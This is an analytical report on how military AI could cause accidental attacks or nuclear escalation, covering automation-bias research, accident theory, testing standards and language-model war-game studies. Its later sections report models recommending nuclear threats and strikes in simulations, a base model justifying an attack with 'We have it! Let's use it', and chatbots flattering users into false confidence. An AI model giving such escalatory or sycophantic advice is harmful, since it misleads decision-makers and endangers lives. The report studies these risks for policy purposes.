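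The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted in its 2005 review that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties near about 60 Patriot units. A battery therefore had millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft, and even a very rare fault was likely to kill someone. The Army had automated so much because a ballistic missile leaves operators little time to think, and the batteries did engage nine Iraqi missiles. But John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns, concluded that crews had placed unwarranted and uncritical trust in the system, so having a person at the controls had provided little protection.

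More recent incidents are harder to attribute to machines. A US missile strike on an Iranian elementary school in 2026 killed more than 150 people, and critics soon blamed AI. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign instead blamed human error. Military Times cites preliminary findings that US Central Command drew up the coordinates from outdated intelligence, which did not show that the site now contained a school. It is still unknown whether anyone verified the target.

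Even if no AI model made the mistake, faster targeting may have made it harder to catch, because a military that speeds up target selection without adding people to check targets gives each checker less time per target. Software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the campaign's first 24 hours, Military Times reports, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, about one every 86 seconds. Assuming one analyst needs half an hour to check a target properly, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours, or more than 60 analysts working eight-hour shifts, though planners may have checked many targets before the war. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, said there was no excuse for failing to verify intelligence. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that he also called targeting a moribund career field and said he could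 barely find people for it as early as 2017.

A recent friendly-fire incident in Kuwait can't yet be added to this evidence because its cause is disputed. According to New Lines Magazine's *A friendly fire incident in Kuwait points to the peril of AI*, most observers suspected a Kuwaiti-operated Patriot, but anonymous sources quoted in *The Wall Street Journal* blamed a Kuwaiti F/A-18.

### Experiments on automation bias

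Laboratory studies have found automation bias since the 1990s. In one of the best known, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) had students monitor instruments in a simulated cockpit. Some students had a computer aid that flagged most important events. When the aid failed to flag an event, those students responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. The instruments showed both groups the same information, so the aid had made people less watchful.

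The largest test in a military setting is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by the political scientists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults from the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some participants received advice said to come from an AI system, others received advice from a human analyst, and a control group received none. Participants could change their first answer after seeing the advice. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how thoroughly the adviser had supposedly been tested, and measured how much each participant knew about AI.

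Participants who knew the least about AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. Task difficulty and self-confidence also affected how often participants changed their answers. If soldiers behave the same way, giving a chatbot and a short course to more than a million staff could move many of them from mild distrust to too much trust. But the participants were members of the public who faced no consequences, and professional training could make soldiers more careful, or more trusting, as it did with the Patriot crews.

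Two newer studies of language models also support a higher value of *m*. Defense One (2026) describes a January study from Wharton in which people using these models spent less and less time checking the results and relied on the AI's judgement even when they knew it was wrong. The researchers call this "cognitive surrender". A Princeton paper published in February found that a chatbot's habit of agreeing with its users gives them false confidence and reinforces what they already believe. That would be a problem for an analyst who already suspects a ship of smuggling. Defense One also quotes a warning that AI may discourage experienced analysts from following the hunches that help them spot rare exceptions. Neither study measured how often intelligence staff pass on a false report, so they don't show how much higher *m* should be.

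### Whether organisations can prevent accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that adding more checks, one response to such findings, cannot make every system safe. He had studied the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small faults combined in a way that operators could not understand at the time. Perrow considered such accidents unavoidable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. In an interactively complex system, parts affect each other in ways nobody planned or can easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step follows another too quickly for people to intervene. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system is built, even if they are rare.

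Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and other researchers at Berkeley were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power stations, which run dangerous and complex operations with few serious accidents. These high-reliability organisations, as the researchers called them, put safety first, train constantly, build in backups and let junior staff stop an operation, so that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier deck can halt a landing.

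Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear forces in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He expected this to be an easy case for the high-reliability theory, since the forces had strict discipline, ample money and strong reasons to avoid mistakes, and there had been no accidental nuclear war. But in the archives he found a long series of close calls, some of which were made possible by safety measures. For example, the Air Force kept a nuclear-armed B-52 flying near the early-warning radar at Thule in Greenland, so that its crew could report whether the radar had been attacked or had merely lost contact. In 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from the base. If it had hit the radar and its bombs had detonated, commanders might have mistaken the accident for the start of a Soviet attack. Sagan also found that military units had reasons to hide their mistakes, which makes it harder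 to learn from them.

Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. His evidence shows that dangerous accidents kept happening in a well-run force, but not how likely it was that one of them would cause a war. La Porte and Rochlin objected that they had never claimed any organisation could be free of accidents. Despite this dispute, both theories imply that extra time makes a system safer.

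The ship case had much of the complexity Perrow describes, because readers could not see how the chatbot had reached its answer or that AI had written the report. But it was only loosely coupled, so officials had time to stop the boarding before it began. AI that shortens the interval between a report and an attack would remove some of that protection. The effect of Hegseth's order to eliminate "blockers" therefore depends on which delays it removes. Cutting the wait for a software contract adds little risk, while cutting a second reading of the intelligence could add a great deal.

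### The standards for safety-critical systems

Engineers who build systems that can kill people usually have to show in advance that dangerous failures are rare enough. In civil aviation, regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. The US military's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882E, requires developers to list the hazards, rate how severe and how likely each one is, reduce the risk, and have an official of suitable rank accept what remains. The more control software has over a hazard, the more rigorously developers must analyse and test it.

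Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that general-purpose AI models should meet the same kind of standard when armed forces use them. They use the term "safety revisionism" for replacing established safety methods with vaguer ones that are easier to pass.

The older approach demands a lot of testing. If a system passes *n* independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below roughly 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that a model makes a dangerous error less than once in 10,000 uses therefore takes about 30,000 tests without one. A limit of one in a million takes three million tests, or 100,000 a day for a month. The tests must also resemble the situations the model will meet in war, which nobody can fully predict, and a replacement model has to go through all of them again. Hegseth's target of fielding new models within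 30 days would leave enough time to demonstrate the one-in-10,000 limit on some tasks, but hardly enough to demonstrate the one-in-a-million limit on tasks that need an expert to judge each answer.

In response, Hegseth argues that delay is the greater risk, and Pentagon officials point out that people, not AI, make the lethal decisions. Hegseth's argument has some merit where the existing method is bad. If people working from old databases already choose wrong targets, an imperfect model that detects a new school could save lives, and some people would die if the department waited for near-perfect reliability. To find out whether delay is riskier for a particular use, the department would have to compare the errors people make with and without the model under the same time pressure.

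The second argument is weaker because it makes safety depend on human review, which time pressure and automation bias undermine. A developer who counts on operators to catch errors should have to show how often they do. Office software may also escape this scrutiny, because a chatbot that formats documents is not a weapon and seems to pose no physical hazard, but in the ship case armed troops and aircraft went into action because of such a document.

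### Why most errors stay local

Most wrong outputs never lead to an attack, and most wrongful attacks do not start a war. When a Patriot battery shoots down an ally's aircraft, the two governments hold an inquiry. When a missile hits a school during a war, many people may die and the attack may be unlawful, but the two sides are already fighting, and neither may be able or willing to use nuclear weapons.

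Even deadly mistakes between nuclear powers have ended without war. In 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing 269 people, including a member of the US Congress. In 1999 American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens, because planners had the wrong location for a different target and their databases did not show the embassy's new address. In each case the other government protested angrily but did not retaliate with force. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because even if the *Yinhe* dispute and these two attacks had each carried a 20% chance of war, there would still have been about a 51% chance that none of them led to war (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

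An error is more likely to start a war when a nuclear power believes that the attack on it was deliberate and expects another. It is more likely to believe this during a crisis, when both sides have forces on alert, and when the error hits something important, such as a command post or a missile submarine. The United States could explain the Belgrade bombing over several days, but an explanation is useless if the other side's commanders have only minutes to respond. False warnings of nuclear attack are the extreme case. AI systems that advise leaders to escalate could also turn a smaller error into a larger one.

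Shared models also make it more likely that several offices will make the same mistake. Suppose that three intelligence offices each have a 10% chance of misreading the same shipment. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together one time in a thousand. If all three put the same material into the same model, they could be wrong together as often as one time in ten. A commander who saw three matching reports would have good reason to trust them if the errors were independent but much less if the offices had shared a model, and might not know whether they had. Giving everyone the same new model within weeks makes such sharing more common. The military can reduce the danger by requiring reports to name the model and the original evidence, and by having someone check that evidence without AI before forces move against another nuclear power.

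## How AI advice and speed can escalate a crisis

A false report or a mistaken attack grows into a war only if the two sides keep responding to each other with more force. AI can make this more likely by recommending force to commanders, by controlling forces that react to each other too fast for people to intervene, or by giving leaders more information than they can weigh. Researchers have collected the most data on AI advice, usually by having language models play war games.

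### Advice that favours force

Suppose a rival's warships approach a disputed island. A staff officer asks a decision-support system for options, and it returns a ranked list with a missile strike near the top and no mention of a private call to the other government. The commander has an hour to decide and chooses the strike from the list. The rival's leaders can't tell that software suggested it, so they treat it as a considered decision and ask their own staff how to respond. Their staff may use a similar system. A person approves every step, so both governments comply with a rule requiring human involvement in the decision.

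Models might favour force because of their training texts. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, suggest that international relations scholars write more about how conflicts escalate than about how they calm down, and that models may have picked up the same emphasis. They did not test this idea. What the user asks also matters, since an officer who asks only how to hold an island may get an answer that ignores the consequences of a wider war.

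AI advice changes the risk only if a leader acts differently because of it. Suppose that in 20 of 100 hypothetical crises the system recommends force where the staff alone would have advised restraint, and that in another eight it recommends restraint where the staff would have advised force. If the leader follows the system in a quarter of each kind of disagreement, its advice adds five uses of force and prevents two, a net increase of three. To estimate the effect of a system's advice, an analyst therefore needs to know how often it recommends force, what people would have recommended in the same crises, and how often leaders follow the system when the two disagree.

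### Automated forces that react to each other

Paul Scharre, in *Army of None*, compares the danger of fast automated forces with the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. US regulators traced the crash to a program selling 75,000 futures contracts at a rate based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed trading firms bought the contracts and resold them to each other, which raised the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, yet their combined holdings grew by only about 200. An automatic safeguard at the exchange then halted trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover. Scharre calls the military equivalent a "flash war" and points out that no outside authority can halt both sides of a war.

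Two programs that react to each other can escalate even when each follows a sensible rule. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking absurd prices for a textbook about flies. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, while the other set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of adjustments therefore multiplied the prices by about 1.27, and the book eventually cost more than $23 million.

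Something similar can happen when two armed forces respond to each other automatically. If one side answers each attack with *a* times the force it received, and the other with *b* times, then after *n* rounds the level of force has changed by a factor of

(*a* × *b*)^*n*

With *a* = 1.2 and *b* = 0.9, the force grows by 8% a round and doubles in about nine rounds. If the second side lowers *b* to 0.8, the product *ab* falls to 0.96 and the fighting dies down, so one sufficiently cautious side can stop the spiral. Faster systems complete more rounds before anyone can intervene. If officers need five minutes to understand what is happening and stop it, the systems complete ten rounds first when each takes 30 seconds, whereas officers can intervene during the first round when it takes an hour.

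Unlike trading programs, ships and aircraft take time to move, and launchers run out of missiles. A flash war is therefore easier to imagine between computer networks, or between swarms of drones that already face each other across a border. Directive 3000.09 also requires American autonomous weapons to stop or get an operator's input if they cannot finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended. This requirement partly substitutes for a trading halt, but it does not bind the other side.

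No war is known to have started this way, so the best evidence comes from exercises. In *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the RAND Corporation describe a war game in which people commanded partly automated forces in East Asia. They found that the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. One game shows that this can happen, but not how often it would happen between real forces.

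### Leaders with too much information

AI can also use up the time leaders need to think by producing more warnings, images and assessments than anyone can review. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could set off a nuclear war by amplifying people's cognitive blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming decision-makers with information during a crisis. An overwhelmed leader may defer to the system's recommendation out of automation bias, or may simplify the problem by focusing on one consideration, such as not looking weak.

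The psychologist Paul Slovic has spent decades studying one such blind spot, which he calls psychic numbing. People's concern tends to grow much more slowly than the number of lives at stake. In a 1997 study by David Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues, volunteers placed a higher value on aid that would save 4,500 refugees when the camp held 11,000 people than when it held 250,000. A leader reading a table of options might fail to feel the difference between one million expected deaths and ten million. However, the volunteers were not heads of state, and nobody can run the experiment with a real war at stake.

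People under pressure can misread accurate data from a computer. On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes*, while fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. The captain had only a few minutes to decide whether to fire. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing, but members of the crew told him it was descending towards them. The Navy's investigators concluded that the crew had unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected.

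The *Vincennes* case suggests that more accurate data doesn't help a crew that has no time to use it. But an AI system that pointed out the crucial fact, that the aircraft was climbing, might have saved the aircraft. AI's effect on overload therefore depends on whether commanders use it to filter the information they receive or to collect more.

### War games with earlier language models

Rivera and colleagues tested five models that are now old: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base, a version of GPT-4 without the training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. In each simulation, eight copies of one model governed eight fictional countries for 14 days. Each day, each copy could send messages and take up to three other actions, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear attack. The researchers ran each model ten times from each of three starting points (a neutral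 situation, the aftermath of an invasion and the aftermath of a cyberattack), for 150 simulations in all. They scored each action by severity, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for a nuclear attack.

All five models escalated at first, sometimes suddenly, and built up their armed forces even when nobody had attacked them. GPT-3.5's average score in the neutral situation rose from about 10 to 26, but most of the increases between the start and the end of the simulations were not statistically significant. Nuclear attacks were rare, at 0.21% of GPT-3.5's actions in the neutral situation and none of GPT-4's or Claude 2's. By contrast, about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear, and it once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for an attack.

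GPT-4-Base is a poor guide to the models that companies sell. But the contrast with GPT-4 suggests that training has a large effect on escalation, and Rivera and colleagues warn that users can undo safety training fairly easily. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" is a separate issue, because a company can drop a contractual restriction without changing how its model behaves. A military that retrains a model to refuse less, however, could also change the model's advice on escalation.

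Rivera and colleagues' simulations had no human players, but *Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with people. In that study, 214 national security experts played a fictional crisis between the United States and China in teams, and language models then answered in the teams' place. People and models agreed considerably on the broad course of action, but the models could be more aggressive, and changes to the scenario significantly affected their answers. The models were also bad at imitating different kinds of people. Their choices did not change significantly when the researchers described the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. The game had no nuclear options, so the study provides little evidence about how models compare with experts at the nuclear threshold.

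The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* (2025), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a think tank in Washington, tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts. Qwen2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest version of Llama 3.1 recommended significantly more escalation than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models also often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. A military that chooses a model for its writing or coding ability may therefore unknowingly pick one that gives more aggressive advice.

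### Payne's nuclear crises

The best-known experiment with newer models is in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) by Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

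Every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions included surrender, conventional attack, nuclear threats and the destruction of cities. Both sides moved at the same time. The game randomly replaced some nuclear-level choices with more severe ones to represent accidents, which only the side responsible would recognise as unintended.

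Payne arranged the actions on a numbered ladder but gave the models only the descriptions. He then calculated the share of each model's 14 games in which it reached certain levels.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

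Gemini chose all-out nuclear war once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which the prompt warned of an imminent enemy strike. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a choice that was already extreme.

GPT-5.2 reached the level of a limited strike in all of its games with a deadline but only 17% of its games without one. It lost every open-ended game it played against another model. A tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have thought it cautious. In a contest over minerals that would end on turn 15, however, it wrote in its reasoning that the alternative to nuclear use was "certain strategic defeat". Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the rest of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes.

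After a nuclear signal, threat or strike by one model, the opposing model de-escalated in only 25% of 268 cases. No model ever chose any of the eight actions that gave ground, which ranged from a symbolic concession to complete surrender.

### What the 95% counts

News reports often repeat the 95% figure from Payne's study but differ on what it measures. The headline of King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026) applies it to signalling, which includes alerts and threats without any attack. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* applies it to nuclear use and gives the count as 20 of 21 matches.

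Both versions come from Payne's paper, which reports 95% for two different things. At least one side engaged in nuclear signalling in all 21 games, and both sides did in 95% of them. Payne also reports that 95% of games "saw tactical nuclear use", meaning that at least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives 95% as the share of games in which at least one side signalled, but that share was 100%.

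The figure for nuclear use may be somewhat too high, because Payne counted every action from a limited strike upwards, and two of the higher actions are only threats. One targets cities and demands surrender, and the other is a final warning. A model that went straight to one of these threats would be counted as using nuclear weapons even if it had fired none. Payne mentions three cases in which such a threat came before any nuclear use. If there were no others, at least 17 of the 21 games (81%) involved a nuclear strike. Some of those strikes may have been accidents, since at least one accident occurred in 86% of games.

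Live Science's *AI war games almost always escalate to nuclear strikes, simulation shows* gives another pair of figures, about 75% for tactical nuclear use and about half for threats of strategic strikes. The 75% is close to 76%, the average of the three models' own rates, which suggests that it measures how often a given player used tactical weapons, not how often at least one player in a game did. Live Science also reports that no model voluntarily chose all-out war, but Gemini did.

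Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) makes a similar mistake about deterrence. It reports that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after an enemy used nuclear weapons, but that figure also includes responses to signals and threats. For actions at the level of a limited strike or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% (four of 28 cases) in another.

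### The benchmark of August 2026

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, tested GPT-5.2 again, along with seven other models, including newer versions of Claude and Gemini. In this joint project of CSIS and the company Scale AI, they asked the models separate multiple-choice questions, whereas Payne had two models fight a crisis over many turns, so the study is not a replication of Payne's.

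The researchers wrote 151 scenarios, about half of them on escalation. They created thousands of versions by changing which country the model advised and, in some, adding sentences about a threat to that country's survival. They asked every question five times, with the answers in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, a model could choose not to escalate, to threaten or use conventional force, or to threaten or use nuclear weapons.

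The results appear far less escalatory than Payne's. No model chose nuclear use in more than 1.9% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. Nuclear threats were more common, appearing in 8% to 22% of answers. Jensen and colleagues worry that advisers that suggest such threats so readily could help normalize them.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from what they counted. Payne counted games, and an average game lasted almost 16 turns, or about 31 decisions across both sides. If each decision independently had a 1.9% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 45% of games (1 − 0.981^31) would contain at least one. This is still well below the share in Payne's study. The rest of the gap could come from the rules of his game, the models' reactions to each other or differences between the models tested. By the same arithmetic, a model that rarely gives dangerous advice could still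 cause trouble in a long crisis if its users followed its advice every time.

A model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24% of questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something milder in others. One officer might therefore be advised to make a nuclear threat while another who asked the same question was not. A more consistent model is not necessarily safer, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

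How often models chose a nuclear threat or strike depended a good deal on which country they advised. The average was 31% of answers when they advised North Korea and about 10% when they advised the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because countries have different nuclear doctrines and an adviser might reasonably take them into account.

### From a game to a real crisis

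The rules of Payne's game rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more severe action usually gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, and a large enough lead won the game. The prompts also encouraged escalation. In one scenario, the prompt stated that success required "decisive nuclear action", and in another that "all options must be considered". Conceding usually meant losing territory, so the models' refusal to concede may have been due as much to the game's design as to the models themselves. Real leaders can gain from a concession. In 1962, Kennedy's secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey helped end the Cuban missile crisis.

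Payne answers a related objection, that the Cold War setting led the models to imitate the Cold War. He points out that each model played both countries and that the three models behaved very differently with the same information. Since all three faced the same setting and rules, this is good evidence that the models really differ, but weaker evidence that the behaviour they shared would appear in another game.

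The lack of real stakes is harder to fix. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, though he also says human restraint may be more fragile than its record since 1945 implies. People in war games face no real danger either, and their record is mixed. Reid Pauly (2018) found that the officials and experts who played old American war games were reluctant to use nuclear weapons. But the political scientist Paul Bracken describes a 1983 Pentagon game, Proud Prophet, that escalated to a nuclear war with half a billion dead. So heavy nuclear use in a game is not unique to machines. The models' nuclear use would be stronger evidence against them if experts had played Payne's scenarios under the same rules and chosen differently.

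The models in these experiments also had more power than any government has given them. Payne writes that nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions, and he is concerned about their growing use for analysis and advice. A model's choice took effect at once in his game, whereas a recommendation in a government would pass through officers, lawyers, ministers and often allies, any of whom might reject it or never see it. A few might increase the danger, for example by citing the model to support a strike they already wanted.

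Multiple-choice tests leave out much of what a good adviser might suggest. Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of questions, and models chose it in 12 of 64 answers on escalation. Across all topics, the alternatives the models proposed often combined the listed options or attached conditions to them, such as diplomacy backed by pressure. The researchers defend fixed options because military planners also give leaders a short list of courses of action, and because fixed answers let them change one thing at a time. Both points are fair, but in practice staff could ask the model to explain itself or to find a peaceful option. Nobody knows how much that would change its advice.

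Prompt wording can also affect what models recommend. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike, DeepSeek-V3.2 chose nuclear options 8.3 percentage points more often, and GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7 about four points more often. The other five models did not change significantly. Jensen and colleagues also cite a study by Touchent in which some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. Rivera and colleagues accept that their prompts probably affected their results, but argue that a real military would also give its models goals and a history of the conflict, so similar tendencies could still appear.

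All of these results apply to particular model versions. Payne expected newer models to soon replace the ones he tested and perhaps to behave differently, and Jensen and colleagues do not extend their findings to whole model families. A military would therefore have to use its own instructions and data to repeat such tests on each new model.

### What an estimate can take from these studies

In the formula for the risk increment, AI advice affects *r*, the relative increase in the probability of a dangerous event such as a nuclear war. The experiments give some reason to expect *r* to be positive where leaders rely on a model under a deadline. The most direct evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues, who compared models with experts, though the two agreed on much. Evidence from models alone is weaker, because the effect on risk depends on the advisers a model replaces. A model that threatens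 nuclear war in 10% of crises would raise the risk if it replaced advisers who did so in 1%, but lower it if they did so in 20%.

The studies are more useful for comparing models. On identical questions about escalation, GLM-4.7 chose a nuclear threat or strike in 23% of its answers and ERNIE 4.5 in 8%. A government could reasonably prefer ERNIE, or at least demand an explanation from GLM's supplier. But it should not assume that GLM would cause three times as many wars, because war also depends on whether the advice changes a decision and how a rival responds. The government should also test each model on the task it will do. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was among the least forceful models on escalation, yet it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven.

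No study provides a rate of escalation for real crises. Multiplying the number of nuclear crises expected in a decade by 95% would assume that Payne's scenarios are a representative sample of real crises, that his rules create the same incentives real governments face, and that his models act as heads of state would. Using the smaller percentages in the CSIS benchmark would require the same kind of assumptions. These experiments also don't measure how quickly two automated forces would escalate against each other, because none of them required a model to react within seconds.

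A better experiment would randomly assign military officers to face the same simulated crisis with or without an AI adviser, then compare their decisions. Jensen and colleagues call for part of this work, including expert answers to their scenarios and research on how people and models make decisions together. Repeating the experiment with different models and deadlines would show how much the advice changes officers' decisions in the simulation. That effect is much closer to *r* than how often a model playing alone chooses a nuclear strike.

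## AI in nuclear warning, command and deterrence

A warning of nuclear attack passes through several stages of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) before anyone launches a missile, and people can stop it during most of them. AI's effect on the risk of nuclear war depends on which stages use it and how much the people there rely on it.

### From sensor to launch

The American warning system starts with satellites that detect the heat of a missile's exhaust and radars that track missiles in flight. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, reconstruct what happens next from unclassified accounts. When one sensor system reports a possible attack, operators at NORAD, the US–Canadian command that watches for missiles, hold a "missile display conference" and investigate. If a second kind of sensor confirms the report, they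 call a "threat assessment conference". If NORAD is then highly confident that the attack is real, a "missile attack conference" brings in the president, who can order a launch or wait. Crews in submarines, bombers and missile silos check that an order is authentic before carrying it out.

If missiles are fired from another continent, the president has at most half an hour to decide on a response. If a submarine fires them from near the coast, there may be effectively no time to order a coordinated response after detection is confirmed.

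Hand-written rules have automated parts of nuclear operations for decades (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019), but machine learning is newer there. In September 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) or its formal decision procedures (*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*). In June 2026, Scharre and Depp mentioned work on AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack, but judged that nuclear uses were "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work (*Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*).

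| Stage | Role of AI in the United States |
|---|---|
| Intelligence about a rival's plans and forces | In use |
| Detecting and assessing a launch | Automated with hand-written rules; some former officials want more AI |
| Advising the president | Planned |
| Deciding to launch | Ruled out |
| Protecting the networks that carry orders | Work under way |

General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which oversees the country's nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that his command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping the AI subordinate to people.

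### What the pledge on human control covers

The United States promised in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keep a human in the loop "for all actions critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that American officials spent a couple of years seeking this statement. He doesn't call it an agreement, because the two governments only put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting.

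The 2024 statement is narrower than the 2022 American promise, which also covers "informing" the president. Both the 2024 statement and the later agreement between Trump and Xi allow AI to prepare the warning and the options on which a person acts. Even under the 2022 promise, an officer who passes on a machine's assessment without checking it might count as the human in the loop.

In the defence policy act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board can't waive this principle because it is in a statute. But the principle concerns how the forces carry out the decision, and doesn't settle how much AI may shape the intelligence that informs the decision.

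In late 2025, more than 110 states voted for a UN resolution on the risks of AI in NC3 that called for human control. The United States and Russia voted against the resolution, which is not binding. A vote against it doesn't show that a government wants machines to launch its missiles, but nuclear states have been reluctant to make human control a shared rule. As Shanahan notes, the State Department drafted a sentence on human control of nuclear weapons for its political declaration on military AI, but the final version does not mention nuclear weapons.

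### AI before the launch decision

In a ChinaTalk interview, Chris McGuire, a former State Department arms control expert, says it is "profoundly wrong" to summarise these pledges as "no AI in NC3", as some people do. He expects AI to be hugely beneficial in early warning and wants to exclude it only from the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan, who ran Project Maven before he retired, agrees that a person must make that decision but worries more about what that person has been led to believe. He warns that AI in conventional weapons, sensors and intelligence systems will indirectly influence nuclear decisions, and that leaders may not know it has.

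An old American procedure shows how this could happen. According to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer quoted by Barrett and colleagues, NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence about whether an attack was likely. Positive signs from any two of the three justified high confidence. During a crisis, an intelligence estimate that the enemy was about to strike and one faulty sensor could together produce a high-confidence warning. If a similar procedure is still in use, an error like the one about the Chinese ship's cargo could supply half the evidence needed for a high-confidence warning of nuclear attack, even if the warning system itself used no AI.

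In the early 1980s, the Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, but officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their fears. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes how this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise. A modern model could reproduce its users' assumptions in the same way, in output that looks like an independent finding.

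Only one of the six scenarios that Maas and colleagues examine gives AI authority over the weapons, letting it authorise a launch or draw up the target list without supervision. In the other five, AI puts decision-makers under time pressure, fails in a system on which nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) depends (such as an electrical grid), spreads false information among leaders, helps hackers attack NC3, or helps a state find its rival's nuclear forces. Hacking and false information could also let a third party provoke a war between two nuclear states, which Maas and colleagues call catalytic escalation.

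A ban on AI launch decisions prevents only part of this danger. Shanahan therefore wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. Disclosure would help a president who has time to ask questions, but it would help less if the president had to decide within minutes.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a massive Soviet missile attack. Someone had fed a training exercise into the live warning computer. Missile crews went on alert, fighters took off, and the president's airborne command post took off without him aboard. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and within minutes judged the alarm false.

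On 3 June 1980, command posts received warnings of incoming missiles. Staff recognised the alarm as false because the number of missiles kept changing in a way that made no sense for a real attack. The same thing happened three days later, as HuffPost's *The Top 10 Reasons to Reduce the Risk of Accidental Nuclear War* recounts. NORAD's computers constantly sent test messages reporting zero missiles, and a faulty chip had replaced some zeros with twos.

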